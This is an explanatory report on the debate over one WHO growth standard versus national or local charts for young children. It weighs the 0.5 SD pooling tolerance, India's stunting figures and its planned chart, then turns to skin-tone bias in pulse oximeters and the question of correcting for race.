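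The 3% figure makes the sites sound more alike than they were, because variance is measured in squared units. The square root of 0.034 is about 0.18, so a typical site's average was about 0.18 SD from the overall average. If every site had been 0.5 SD away, the share would still have been only 25%. The estimate is also rough, because it relies on six sites and its standard error is nearly two thirds as large as the estimate. When a site was ahead at one age but not at another, part of that difference was counted in the remaining 26.6%.

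The second test compared each site's average with the pooled average at nine ages. While designing the study, the team decided that pooling would be appropriate if the differences were below 0.5 SD. This limit came from a statistics textbook for the behavioural sciences by Jacob Cohen, who called a difference of 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because the team chose the limit in advance, it could not have picked one to suit the results, but Cohen's labels have no particular connection with children's health.

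Every site passed, one of them narrowly. Norwegian babies were 0.49 SD (1.2 cm) longer than average at six months, but only 0.10 SD longer by 18 months. Ghanaian children were close to average for their first three years and 0.46 SD above it at five. Omani children had the lowest average at seven of the nine ages.

The researchers also recalculated the curves with each site left out in turn, and the average never moved by more than 0.10 SD. This shows that no single site determined the standard, but it is weak evidence that the sites were alike. Each site contributed only about a sixth of the children, so removing one that is 0.5 SD above the average lowers the average by only about 0.1 SD.

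The researchers found a "striking similarity" in growth and pooled all six sites. They explained this decision on policy as well as statistical grounds. They had chosen countries from different world regions partly for health advocacy. They considered dropping the most unusual sites or adjusting for parents' height, but found neither option convincing technically or as policy. They also asked how anyone would adjust a chart for children of mixed ethnicity. WHO still recommends the standard for all children under five, regardless of ethnicity.

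### What half a standard deviation means

The clearest recent statement of the dispute is a debate in the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition*. *Should a single growth standard be used to judge the nutritional status...* (Borghi and Sachdev, 2024) argues "yes". A companion article argues "no", and the two participants wrote a joint summary of where they agree. The journal assigned the sides and warns that participants may have to defend a view they do not hold, but here the sides fit what both had published before. Elaine Borghi works for WHO and did the statistical analysis for the 2006 pooling decision. Harshpal Singh Sachdev, a paediatrician in New Delhi, has co-written a proposal to adjust WHO's standard for India.

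Sachdev calls the tolerance of 0.5 SD arbitrary and far too wide. He argues that children chosen so strictly should be nearly identical in length, and would accept a gap of at most 0.2 SD, because nutrition programmes in poor settings typically add only 0.1 to 0.2 SD to children's length, if they add anything. The best result he cites, a gain of 0.46 SD, came from a trial among the urban poor in India that combined health care, nutrition, sanitation and psychosocial support from before conception. With a tolerance of 0.5 SD, a difference larger than that entire gain could count as negligible.

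The study would have failed Sachdev's rule. Of its 54 comparisons between a site and the pooled average, 20 (37%) differed by more than 0.2 SD and 10 by more than 0.3 SD. Every site exceeded 0.2 SD at least once. Chance explains few of these gaps. Even in the small samples of older children, mostly between 70 and 100 per site at each age, sampling error alone would produce a gap of more than 0.2 SD in only about one comparison in twenty.

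Sachdev also objects to comparing sites with the pooled average rather than with each other. The widest gap in the published averages, between Ghanaian and Indian five-year-olds, is 3.8 cm, or 0.78 SD. Both groups' averages were within 0.5 SD of the pooled average, but on opposite sides of it.

In the joint summary, the "yes" side replies that programme effects depend on local conditions and should not serve as thresholds for comparing growth. This is a reasonable objection to Sachdev's benchmark, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.5 SD.

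The choice affects how many healthy children health workers will classify as stunted. WHO puts the cut-off at 2 SD below the average of its standard, so 2.3% of children in a healthy population that matches the standard fall below it because some people are naturally short. The next table shows how this share changes in healthy populations that are somewhat taller or shorter, assuming a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread.

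| Average height of a healthy population | Share classed as stunted |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD above the standard | 0.6% |
| Same as the standard | 2.3% |
| 0.2 SD below the standard | 3.6% |
| 0.5 SD below the standard | 6.7% |

A population just inside WHO's tolerance could thus have almost three times the expected share of "stunted" children even if none of them were undernourished. At Sachdev's limit, the excess would be a little over one child in a hundred.

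The effect is larger in a poor country, where many more children are near the cut-off. Finaret and Taylor-Forde cite Brazil, where the prevalence of stunting fell from 37.1% in 1974 to 7.1% in 2007. With the same assumptions as in the table, a prevalence of 37.1% means that the average child is 1.67 SD below the standard. If healthy children in such a country would be 0.5 SD below the standard, a chart lowered by that amount would class about 20% of the same children as stunted. It would exclude nearly half of the children the standard classes as stunted, although both charts would still show a serious problem.

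In tall populations, doctors risk overlooking sick children. Christesen, Pedersen and colleagues (2016), in *Short Stature*, studied European children with growth disorders. In seven of the nine countries, the share of under-fives with growth hormone deficiency who were below the cut-off was 8 percentage points lower on WHO's standard than on their national chart. This probably overstates the problem, because the children were already taking growth hormone or about to start, and their doctors may well have used national charts to identify them. Some of the researchers worked for Novo Nordisk, which makes the hormone the children received.

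### Hidden deprivation or healthy difference?

Six sites are too few to represent the world, so critics have looked for evidence elsewhere. The largest collection is a 2014 review by Natale and Rajagopalan, which compared WHO's averages with studies of 11 million children from 55 countries or ethnic groups. It concentrated on economically advantaged children. Sachdev reports its results for three measurements:

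| Measurement | Averages at least 0.5 SD from WHO's | Averages at least 0.25 SD away at four or more ages |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 20% | 46% |
| Weight | 31% | 62% |
| Head circumference | 54% | 74% |

Christesen and colleagues report that, among the outliers for height, Europeans were generally taller than the standard, while children from Saudi Arabia and Asian Indians were shorter. A defender of the standard could point out that 80% of the average heights were within WHO's tolerance.

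Borghi argues that these studies did not select children as strictly as WHO did, and that surveys which measure each child once cannot apply WHO's rules on feeding and living conditions. For example, *Differences between WHO Growth Standards and China Growth Standards in Assessing the Nutritional Status of Children Aged 0–36 Months Old* (2019) notes that the survey behind China's chart included children who had not been breastfed and left out babies with low birth weight. WHO required breastfeeding and kept full-term babies with low birth weight, reasoning that in well-off families they are probably small but normal. Such differences could produce a gap between two charts even if the populations were the same. Finaret and Taylor-Forde similarly criticise a study in South-East Asia whose researchers preferred local curves although they could not apply WHO's rules on anaemia, breastfeeding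 or family income.

Sachdev answers that WHO's own curves from two to five also rely on children measured once, and that nobody has established the size or direction of the bias in the other studies. For newborns, there is stricter evidence from the INTERGROWTH-21st project, which used criteria similar to WHO's in eight urban populations. Indian babies were still 0.3 SD shorter and 1 SD lighter than the pooled average. Borghi's point about loose selection does not explain those gaps.

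Strict selection would itself have made the sites more alike if the researchers surveying Ghana, India and Oman judged which families were free of constraints on growth partly by how tall their children were. The selected families were also unusual. Sachdev puts the Indian ones in roughly the richest 1% or 2% of the population.

Wealth doesn't guarantee that children grow to the standard. *Physical Growth in Indian Affluent Children (Birth – 6 Years)* (1994) pooled measurements of well-off children from several Indian cities and found them smaller than European and American children, though those in Ludhiana came close to the foreign charts. Either something still held back growth among rich families in the other cities, or healthy Indian children differ among themselves and a single Indian chart would misjudge some of them, as a global one would.

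Studying migrants is one way to see how children of the same ancestry grow in a different environment. Finaret and Taylor-Forde cite a study by Tarozzi in which children whose families had moved to richer countries caught up over time. Tarozzi did not consider this conclusive, because families who migrate may differ genetically from those who stay. A Dutch study found that children of South Asian descent in the Netherlands were shorter than white children and attributed this to ethnicity, but Finaret and Taylor-Forde object that it did not control for various social and economic factors.

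The comparison between generations is stronger evidence for the single standard. The Norwegian mothers in the WHO study were on average 12 cm (about 1.7 SD) taller than the Omani mothers, but their children differed by only 1.4 cm (about 0.44 SD) at age two. Borghi concludes that good care and nutrition can bring large gains within a single generation, whatever the parents went through. However, part of the parents' gap may have opened after early childhood, and their children could still diverge later. Finaret and Taylor-Forde themselves say the range of normal growth widens as children get older, which is one reason there is no standard above age five.

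de Onis and colleagues think that even the remaining gap in Oman may shrink. Short mothers tend to have smaller babies, and health in Oman has improved a great deal in recent decades, so future mothers should be taller. European populations needed several prosperous generations to reach their present height. Sachdev also accepts that some limits on growth pass from one generation to the next, but replies that no one can remove them in the short term and that it is unrealistic to expect these children to match the standard now.

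The two sides largely agree about the biology but differ about what "healthy" means. A well-fed child may be short because her mother was undernourished as a girl. Borghi would say she is below her potential, while Sachdev would say she may be growing as well as she can. More measurements of her height would not settle which description a growth chart should use.

Finaret and Taylor-Forde argue that no statistical model can account for every influence on height. The influences they list include infections, growth before birth, unequal access to health care and differences within households. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any study that adjusts for a few factors and attributes the rest of a gap to ethnicity. But it also makes the universal standard very hard to refute, because its defenders can always suggest that some unmeasured hardship explains why a group is short.

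Genetics hasn't settled the matter either. de Onis and colleagues cite estimates that 85% to 90% of human genetic variation is within populations and only 10% to 15% between them, and infer that large populations are unlikely to differ significantly in height for genetic reasons alone. But if 10% of the variance in height were between populations, the same square-root calculation as before shows that their averages would typically be about 0.3 SD from the overall average. The genetic estimates are therefore consistent with gaps of the size in dispute, although they do not show that genes cause them.

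### Weight, head size and first steps

WHO justified pooling data from the six sites by comparing length and height, but the standard also covers weight, and a chart for head circumference followed. Sachdev objects that similar length does not imply similar weight, and that WHO has not published the comparison of weights between the sites. WHO left weight out of the comparison because it responds too easily to overfeeding. Sachdev considers this a reason to check it, since the study deliberately recruited affluent families, whose children may be more likely to be overfed. Borghi replies that without a common definition, "overweight" has no meaning and nobody could compare countries.

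The other evidence mostly supports Sachdev here. In the review of 55 groups, more than half of the averages for head circumference were at least 0.5 SD from WHO's, compared with a fifth of those for height. In a separate WHO study of fetal growth, which recruited women without economic or environmental constraints in ten countries, median birth weights ranged from 2,975 to 3,575 grams. Indian infants also have more fat and less lean tissue than infants of the same weight elsewhere.

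In their joint summary, Borghi and Sachdev agree that populations similar in length are not necessarily similar in weight or head circumference. Sachdev wants researchers to reanalyse WHO's original data to measure how much the sites differed in both. Only Sachdev's own list of research priorities includes this reanalysis, although it would be one of the cheapest ways to narrow the dispute.

The WHO study also recorded when children reached six movement milestones at every site except Brazil. Differences between sites made up less than 5% of the variance in the age of crawling, standing alone and walking alone, but nearly 15% for sitting unsupported and for standing or walking with help. A 15% share means a typical gap of almost 0.4 SD. The researchers thought child-care customs were the most likely cause and considered all the children normal. They accepted that healthy populations can differ,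 but again pooled the sites into a single standard.

### What depends on the tolerance

Poverty and illness cause most of the largest height gaps between populations of young children, and no plausible choice of tolerance would change that conclusion. Stunting in Brazil fell by four fifths in 33 years, far too quickly for genetics to explain. The average heights of children from well-off families on five continents were all within half an SD of a common average, whereas the average child in a badly deprived population can be more than 1.5 SD below it.

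The evidence does not show whether gaps of a few tenths of an SD are normal differences between healthy populations or lingering effects of past deprivation. This uncertainty is decisive under Sachdev's tolerance but unimportant under WHO's, although both sides use the same table of averages. WHO's limit has influenced how other researchers judge local charts, or at least matches their habits. *Do Anthropometric Health Risk Indicators of South African Primary School Children Require National Growth Charts?* (2026), a study of older children, treats a gap of about 0.5 SD as a possible sign that a population needs its own chart. By that rule, a fifth of the height averages in the 55-group review would raise the question of a separate chart, and a threshold of 0.25 SD would raise it for many more.

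Choosing a tolerance, like choosing a safety classifier's threshold, depends on which mistakes matter more. A wide tolerance risks labelling healthy children as stunted, while a narrow one leads to more local charts and a greater risk of accepting deprivation as normal. Borghi warns that lower estimates of stunting would weaken governments' commitment to improving children's lives. Sachdev replies that fear of a lower figure is no reason to defend a single standard. Both have a point, because the harm of overlooking deprived children can justify requiring strong evidence before anyone lowers a chart, but it isn't evidence that healthy children are equally tall.

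Borghi and Sachdev agree that researchers should next pool existing data from different countries and compare the benefits and harms of universal and local charts in clinics and public policy. This comparison would be more useful for choosing a tolerance than another survey of heights, because it would show what happens to children whom the two kinds of chart classify differently.

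## What changes when a country uses its own growth chart?

*Do growth standards for Indian children measure up?*, a 2025 explainer from Data For India, gives the example of a boy in India who is 88 cm tall on his third birthday. WHO's median for boys of that age is 96.1 cm and its cut-off for stunting is 88.7 cm, so he counts as stunted by 7 mm. He would probably count as normal on a chart made from Indian children in urban middle-class families. Judging by that chart's effect on the national figures, its cut-off is about a third of a standard deviation lower, or a little over 1 cm at his age.

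The National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 found that about 35% of Indian under-fives were stunted by the WHO standard. In *Should India adopt a country-specific growth reference...*, Subramanian, Khadilkar and colleagues (2023) applied the urban middle-class chart to 211,164 children from the same survey and found that about 24% were stunted. India had roughly 137 million children under five at the time, according to figures given to the Parliament of India, so switching from the WHO standard to the urban middle-class chart would lower the number counted as stunted by some 15 million.

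IFPRI's *India's Growth Story Has a Child Nutrition Problem* (2026) reports that stunting fell from 35.5% in that survey to 29.3% in the next one, in 2023–24. Switching charts would have lowered the figure by nearly twice as much. A government that changed charts between surveys could therefore report a much larger improvement than had really occurred, unless it also recalculated the old figure. Infant and child mortality would be a useful check on whether children's health had improved, but Chatterjee (2026), in *India's Child Health*, notes that the new survey's fact sheets leave it out.

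The choice of chart affects some measures much more than others. According to ThePrint's *ICMR wants to develop India-specific growth reference standards for kids*, using the Indian chart cut the measured rate of wasting (low weight for height) from 19% to 9%, but 29% of children were underweight (low weight for age) on both charts. An official could therefore make the choice of chart look decisive by quoting only stunting, or irrelevant by quoting only underweight.

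### Who wanted an Indian chart

The economist Arvind Panagariya asked in the title of a 2013 article whether India really suffers from worse child malnutrition than sub-Saharan Africa. India's stunting rates were similar to those of much poorer African countries and had fallen slowly despite economic growth. Panagariya argued that Indians are genetically shorter, in which case the WHO standard exaggerates the problem.

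In one of several replies described by Data For India, Seema Jayachandran and Rohini Pande found that firstborn Indian children were taller than firstborn African children, and that India's height disadvantage began with the second child and grew with each later birth. Genes can't explain a gap that depends on birth order, but the way families divide food and care among their children might.

A decade later, a working paper for the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council took up the argument. *Reversing the Gaze* (Sanyal, Arora and Chauhan, 2023) criticised several estimates of India's development by international organisations and called the stunting standard inappropriate. It cited the United States, the United Kingdom and Indonesia as countries with their own standards. These are weak precedents, because the United States uses WHO's charts for children under two, and the other two countries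 use them nationally with minor adaptations.

Some paediatricians worry mainly about overdiagnosis. Verma (2026), in *Regional Indian Growth Charts Significantly Reduce Overdiagnosis of Short Stature and Stunting*, describes a study in which 22.5% of children were stunted by the WHO standard but only 10.2% by regional Indian charts. Verma treats the difference as overdiagnosis, which could lead to needless tests. Dange, Khadilkar and colleagues (2025), in *Double Burden of Malnutrition in Under-Five Children*, compared the WHO standard with Indian charts that two of them had helped to build. The share of under-fives classed as having no growth problem was 50% by the WHO standard and 74% by the Indian charts, and they concluded that the Indian charts prevent misclassification.

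Neither comparison supports that conclusion. When two charts give different results for a child, calling one wrong requires either assuming the other is right or checking the child's health another way. Al-Qerem, Zumot and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Developing Growth Reference Curves for Jordanian Children and Adolescents*, writing that a difference between their new curves and WHO's does not show which is better for patients. They recommended testing both against health outcomes in Jordan.

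Dange and colleagues also found that the share of overweight children fell from 3.5% to 1.9% on the Indian charts. This is awkward for Sachdev, the New Delhi paediatrician who argued against a single standard, because he thinks the WHO standard already misses overweight children in poorer countries. The shares of children classed as too small and too large both fell, which suggests that the Indian charts allow a wider range of sizes and don't just have a lower average.

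Sachdev also objects to how others use the figures. The Global Hunger Index, an annual ranking that uses stunting and wasting rates, placed India 111th of 125 countries in 2023. He says campaigners and the media present small children as starving, and that the shaming pushes the government to hand out more food. Extra food could do harm, because in one Indian survey of 5- to 19-year-olds, more than half of those who were thin or stunted had abnormal blood sugar or blood fats, which doctors usually associate with overeating.

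He has a good case against treating every short child as hungry, but a lower cut-off would not show which of the children still counted as stunted lack food. Purnima Menon of IFPRI, a food policy research institute, traces much of South Asia's stunting to babies being born too small, and says better maternal health and access to healthcare can help, as well as better feeding. A government could accept this and still keep the WHO standard.

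### Who resisted, and why

When Indian officials met to discuss a national standard, many public health researchers and paediatricians objected, according to the news site The Wire, which cited the *Times of India*. They feared that a lower standard would imply that Indian children have little genetic potential to grow, and that stunted children therefore need no help. They also pointed out that the stunting rate would fall without any improvement in children's food, health care or living conditions.

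Finaret and Taylor-Forde warn that parents may not seek care if a local chart with lower expectations shows their child growing normally. Sachdev and Borghi disagree about what parents want. Borghi, the WHO statistician who defends the single standard, says parents want their children to reach their full potential, not just what is typical nearby. Sachdev says parents want to know how a child is doing in the family's circumstances, and that an unreachable target suggests good growth is only for the rich. Neither offers evidence from parents, but they agree that researchers should ask them.

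Some supporters of an Indian chart want realistic targets more than lower figures. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the right chart would help India direct money and effort to the children who need them most. But for children of the same age and sex, heights rank in the same order on both charts. The government could find almost the same children without redefining healthy growth, by keeping the WHO chart and giving priority to those below a lower cutoff.

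Another proposal is to adjust each child's result for the mother's height, which would have cut India's stunting rate from 38% to 25% in the 2015–16 survey. The adjustment applies whatever made the mother short, so doctors would expect shorter children from a woman who grew up hungry. Finaret and Taylor-Forde call it unethical, because many of the conditions that stunted the mother can be improved for her child.

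### What India is building now

In 2023 the health ministry asked the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body, for an Indian study. As of late 2026, ICMR is still collecting data. In the first phase, teams at six sites are recruiting 3,000 pregnant women from fairly affluent families and following their babies to the age of two, according to ThePrint's *ICMR embarks on mammoth exercise*. The Statesman reports that this phase runs from 2025 to 2027.

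ICMR's *Invitation for Expressions of Interest for participation in UNNATI initiative*, from July 2026, sought teams for a second phase. The teams will measure children aged 2 to 18 at about 24 sites, probably around 12,000 to 14,000 in all. ICMR later extended the application deadline to late August. An official told ThePrint that the WHO standard would stay in use until the work was finished.

ICMR has changed its plans since its first call for researchers, *Invitation for Expressions of Interest for participation in Indian Child Growth Reference*, in November 2023. In that call, it promised growth "references", sought urban and rural children from different regions, and noted that WHO's Indian sample came only from South Delhi. In the 2026 call, it promises "standards" and seeks children at schools for wealthy families, with playgrounds and sports facilities. The teams will now select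 children much as WHO did, so the new chart may be closer to WHO's than the urban middle-class one is. Critics could also repeat their complaint about South Delhi, that rich children do not represent India, though this is a much weaker objection to a standard than to a reference.

The official case for the study relies less on genes than Panagariya's did. ICMR says that feeding advice has changed since WHO's study, and that Indians tend to have more body fat at a given size and a higher risk of diabetes and heart disease. It therefore wants a chart showing growth that also keeps those risks low, and in the second phase researchers will take blood samples as well as measurements. If tall or heavy children have worse blood results, that would be a better reason to change the standard than many Indian children being short.

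ICMR will also have to decide whether India is one population. The 2023 call mentions likely regional differences in growth potential, and says the teams will pool their data only after checking the variation between sites against a limit set in advance. WHO did the same, with a limit of half a standard deviation. If the sites fail the test, the argument for an Indian chart becomes an argument for several regional ones, and the method includes no rule for when to stop dividing the population.

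### A chart that makes deprivation normal

The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon show what can happen when very small populations get their own growth charts. The WHO standard classed 23% of Tsimane children as stunted, while the Tsimane's own chart classed none. Finaret and Taylor-Forde note that about half of the Tsimane had hookworm, an intestinal parasite that feeds on blood and can cause anaemia.

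The local chart hides the problem because its cut-off is 2 SD below the population's own average. About 2.3% of children will normally be below that line, however healthy they are. Suppose disease and poor food stunt growth across a whole population, so its average child is 1.5 SD below the WHO standard. The WHO chart classes about 31% of the children as stunted. If conditions worsen and the average falls to 2 SD below the standard, the figure rises to 50%. A local chart that researchers rebuild after each survey would give about 2.3% both times.

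A fixed local chart would at least show the decline, because it compares later children with earlier ones, but it could not show how far the earlier children were from healthy growth. For the same reason, deworming every Tsimane child might make the average child look unusually tall on the local chart, when the children had only moved closer to healthy growth.

The researchers who built and used the Tsimane chart knew that the environment affected the children's growth. They wanted to study how particular conditions affect growth within the population, which a local chart can help with. Finaret and Taylor-Forde accept that a chart fitted to a population gives more precise estimates of a treatment's effect there, but they object that this precision doesn't show whether the children are healthy.

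India's urban middle-class chart is much less extreme. The children measured for it came from families with more money than most, so its norms include only the growth deficits that persist in such families, such as those caused by a mother's poor nutrition in her own childhood. It is unclear how large these deficits are, because the evidence has not settled why well-off Indian children are often shorter than the standard.

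### Who decides which chart counts

WHO publishes the standard but can't make countries use it. Health ministries choose the chart for their own clinics and surveys, and most have chosen WHO's. Borghi counts more than 160 countries that have adopted it, up from 125 in 2011. *Global assessment of childhood growth monitoring* (Koivu, Ashorn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ministries and national paediatric societies in 122 countries. For children under five, 86% of the countries used the WHO standard. Thirty countries used a national chart, but only 11 of them used it exclusively. National charts were more common in Europe and Asia (38% of countries in each) than in Africa (8%).

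These figures are approximate. Fewer than half of European countries replied, and in the 29 countries where both a ministry and a paediatric society responded, only 57% to 78% of their answers matched. Official policy and everyday practice may well differ. Sachdev notes that professional bodies and paediatricians in parts of Europe, and in the United States for children over two, prefer national charts even though more than 125 countries have formally endorsed the WHO's charts.

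Governments can also make mistakes when they adopt a standard. India adopted WHO's growth standard in 2009, but Amar Ujala's *आंकड़ों में गड़बड़ी* (2026) reports that the weight chart in India's public childcare centres leaves out the upper half of the normal range. In a survey of 209,043 children, 11.9% had a normal weight by the WHO standard but were above the normal range on the printed chart. The researchers estimate that this affects about 7.5 million children nationwide. Anyone can compare the chart with WHO's published tables, so correcting it requires no debate about genes or ideals.

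National governments don't control the global figures on child malnutrition. WHO and UNICEF manage that data for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members have agreed to meet by 2030. When a country reports its figures on another chart, UNICEF recalculates them on the WHO standard, according to Finaret and Taylor-Forde. If India had switched to the urban middle-class chart, its government could have reported 24% at home while UNICEF still reported about 35%.

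This answers part of the worry about comparability, as long as the country keeps sharing children's individual heights and ages, which UNICEF would need for the calculation. It also means that a new Indian chart would improve India's place in the Global Hunger Index only if the index's compilers agreed to use it. The objection about weaker pressure on governments still applies, because voters and ministers in India would mostly see the national figure.

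### One chart for the clinic and another for the count?

Some researchers would keep WHO's standard for comparing countries and use local charts for local children. Finaret and Taylor-Forde call this a tautology, since a local chart is bound to fit local children better. Their criticism applies to the usual argument for the proposal, but a better argument is that the two charts serve different purposes. Public statistics measure how far a population is from healthy growth, so they need a fixed standard. A doctor deciding whether one child is ill may do better with a chart that reflects what is common among healthy children in the area.

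Borghi distinguishes assessing an individual from assessing a population. In the clinic, she would use repeated measurements to see whether a child is falling away from the expected curve. The stunting cut-off was never meant to catch every child who is growing poorly. On this view, a clinic doesn't need a local chart, because a healthy but short child will steadily follow a low curve, while a sick one will drop below it.

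Sachdev replies that many doctors in poorer countries have no earlier measurements and must decide from a single one. He also points out that doctors and survey teams use the same diagnoses, which lead to action in both settings. Doctors treat a severely wasted child for acute malnutrition, and a high rate of severe wasting prompts a programme to provide that treatment. He uses this argument against Borghi's distinction, but it also counts against using two charts.

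For example, the government would count the boy who is 88 cm tall as stunted and might budget for his care, while his doctor would tell his parents that his height was normal. Based on the 2019–21 figures, clinics would not diagnose stunting in nearly a third of the children the government counts as stunted. Officials could then conclude that clinics were missing cases, or doctors could conclude that the official count was too high, and both would be right according to the chart they use.

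How much this matters depends on what the diagnosis leads to. Koivu and colleagues asked what health workers do when a child's growth falters, besides general counselling of the parents. Advice on nutrition or health was by far the most common answer, and 91% of respondents named it for infants. Medical investigation and food or vitamin supplements came next. Advice costs little and is unlikely to hurt a healthy child, so a cut-off that includes too many children does little harm. Hormone tests are expensive and can frighten a family, so doctors have more reason to demand a stricter cut-off for them.

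The case for local charts is strongest where researchers have tested them against children's later health. Sachdev cites research in which regional charts identified small newborns at risk of complications better than an international standard did. His evidence that the WHO standard misclassifies children with growth disorders comes largely from Europe, where the concern is that it misses short children who are ill. Neither finding shows that an Indian three-year-old just below WHO's cut-off is healthy.

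A clinic could avoid many of these conflicts by drawing more than one line on the WHO chart. A child below the first line would get advice and another measurement a few months later, and a child below a second, lower line would go for tests. Local evidence could help decide where to put the second line. The boy would then count as stunted in both places, but his doctor would not have to order tests because of 7 mm.

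## What do pulse oximeters and lung function tests show about correction?

The growth chart dispute is entirely about the norm, because a nurse can measure a child's height to within a few millimetres. Some medical instruments get the measurement itself wrong. A pulse oximeter can show a safe oxygen level when a patient's blood is short of oxygen, and this error is more common in people with dark skin. Spirometry, a test of how much air a person can breathe out, is more like a growth chart. Doctors agree on how many litres a patient exhaled but have long disagreed about whether to compare a Black patient with other Black people or with everyone.

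Pulse oximeters and spirometry could both be adjusted for race, and the adjustments would look similar in software. Adjusting an oximeter would be meant to make its reading more accurate, whereas adjusting spirometry changes what counts as normal.

### How skin pigment raises an oxygen reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light when it is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter shines red light (a wavelength of about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940) through a fingertip. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through rises and falls with the pulse. The device compares the two colours:

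R = (red pulse ÷ average red light) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ average infrared light)

The oximeter then converts R into an estimate of oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) gives the formula as saturation = C1 − C2 × R. The manufacturer finds the two constants by testing volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while technicians compare R with the saturation measured in samples of their arterial blood.

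Ordinary oximeters read higher on dark skin because their light-emitting diodes (LEDs) give out a range of wavelengths. If each light had a single wavelength, dividing each pulse by the average light would cancel the effect of melanin, the pigment in skin. Melanin that blocked half of the red light would halve both the red pulse and the average red light, so R would stay the same. But melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer wavelength on average. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this light less strongly, so the red pulse shrinks, R falls and the reading rises. The error grows as oxygen runs low, because the blood contains more haemoglobin without oxygen.

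In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) imitated this effect with nail polish. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a painted glass slide in the path of the light. The polish shifted the centre wavelength of the red light by about 7 nanometres. An ordinary oximeter then read too high, and the error increased as they lowered the oxygen in the blood.

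A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter exposes this error in patients by providing an independent measurement from a sample of arterial blood, rather than through the skin.

### Five home oximeters checked against blood

Researchers have reported since at least 1987 that skin pigment affects pulse oximeters, but many studies used race as a stand-in for skin colour or judged skin colour by eye. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that records the colour of reflected light, in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that NHS England had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home.

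Between June 2022 and August 2024, staff tested the devices on 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. These patients already had tubes in their arteries for routine blood tests, so staff could take an oximeter reading just before each blood sample. The researchers recruited extra patients with darker skin and collected 11,018 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood result.

At the same true oxygen level, the readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for a typical patient with light skin, depending on the device. This difference matters because the NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. When the blood sample showed a saturation of 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin, compared with 1.2%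 to 26.9% for light skin. The rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and a device's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the average reading is correct, about 16% of readings will be above 94% and falsely reassuring. If the average is 1.5 points too high, about 40% will be.

The same bias prevents false alarms. For a patient whose true saturation is 96%, an unbiased device with this scatter would read 94% or lower about 16% of the time, but a device that reads 1.5 points too high would do so only about 4% of the time. Martin and colleagues also found that false positives became less common as skin got darker. All five devices tended to read too low when oxygen was high, so the extra point or so could make readings for darker skin more accurate at those levels. The researchers therefore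 reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. For a patient at home with COVID-19, though, a missed shortage of oxygen could delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm might mean an unnecessary trip to hospital.

The rates may differ in people's homes. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse, and only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less. The five devices were cheap consumer models, so the results may not apply to hospital monitors.

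### Correct the reading or replace the light?

The simplest remedy would be to have the software subtract a fixed amount for Black patients. Benner and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this would help. They use a review by Parr and colleagues, which pooled recent studies and estimated the average error at +1.16 points for Black patients and +0.44 for White patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.48 points compared with 3.80 for White patients. From these numbers, Benner and colleagues calculated that a reading of 94% has a 14% chance of masking a dangerously low saturation, below 88%, in a Black patient and a 7% chance in a White patient.

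Subtracting the extra 0.72 points from Black patients' readings would, by the same formula, reduce the 14% to about 11%. That closes only about half the gap, because subtraction doesn't reduce the extra scatter. Martin and colleagues also found that the devices tended to be worse at telling low oxygen from normal oxygen in patients with darker skin. Likewise, a score correction for a safety classifier can't fix a poor ranking of messages.

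Race is also a crude guide to skin colour. The software would lower the readings of a light-skinned Black patient too much, and would not correct those of a dark-skinned patient from South India. The right amount to subtract also depends on the device and the patient's oxygen level, so subtracting the same amount for everyone recorded as Black would often be wrong.

A correction based on measured skin tone would avoid the racial categories, but skin tone is hard to measure. Martin and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for measuring it and that the result depends on the part of the body measured. Pologe and colleagues point out that a dark-skinned person's finger is often much darker just below the cuticle than under the nail, so a small movement of the clip can change how much melanin the light passes through. This adds to the scatter, which a correction for skin tone would not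 remove either.

Manufacturers could instead recruit more dark-skinned volunteers when they set the two constants. Benner and colleagues say that about 85% of the volunteers usually have light skin. Changing the mix would help dark-skinned patients, but the device would then read too low for people with lighter skin and give them more false alarms. Any device that uses ordinary LEDs and one formula for everybody will be inaccurate for some patients.

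Lasers could avoid this trade-off because each emits almost a single wavelength, which leaves little range for melanin to distort. Pologe and colleagues tested prototype laser oximeters and two commercial LED models on nine people with very dark skin and nine with very light skin, and checked every reading against arterial blood.

| Device | Average error, dark skin | Average error, light skin | Difference |
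|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | +3.07 | +2.27 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | +3.25 | +1.03 | 2.22 |
| Laser prototypes | +0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

Eighteen people is a small sample, and four of the five researchers worked for Zynex, the company that owns the prototypes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved them for clinical use. But the result is what we would expect from the physics, and it matches the result of the nail polish experiment.

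Benner and colleagues estimate that single-wavelength laser light would also help White patients, since everyone has some melanin. In their model, the chance that a reading of 92% or higher hides a saturation below 88% falls from 5.4% to 0.9% for Black patients and from 2.6% to 0.9% for White patients. They got these figures by extending a straight line from two group averages to skin with no melanin, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the actual benefit is close to their estimate, lasers are clearly the best remedy, because nobody would have to record a patient's race or accept more errors in one group to reduce them in another.

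### How much difference should a regulator accept?

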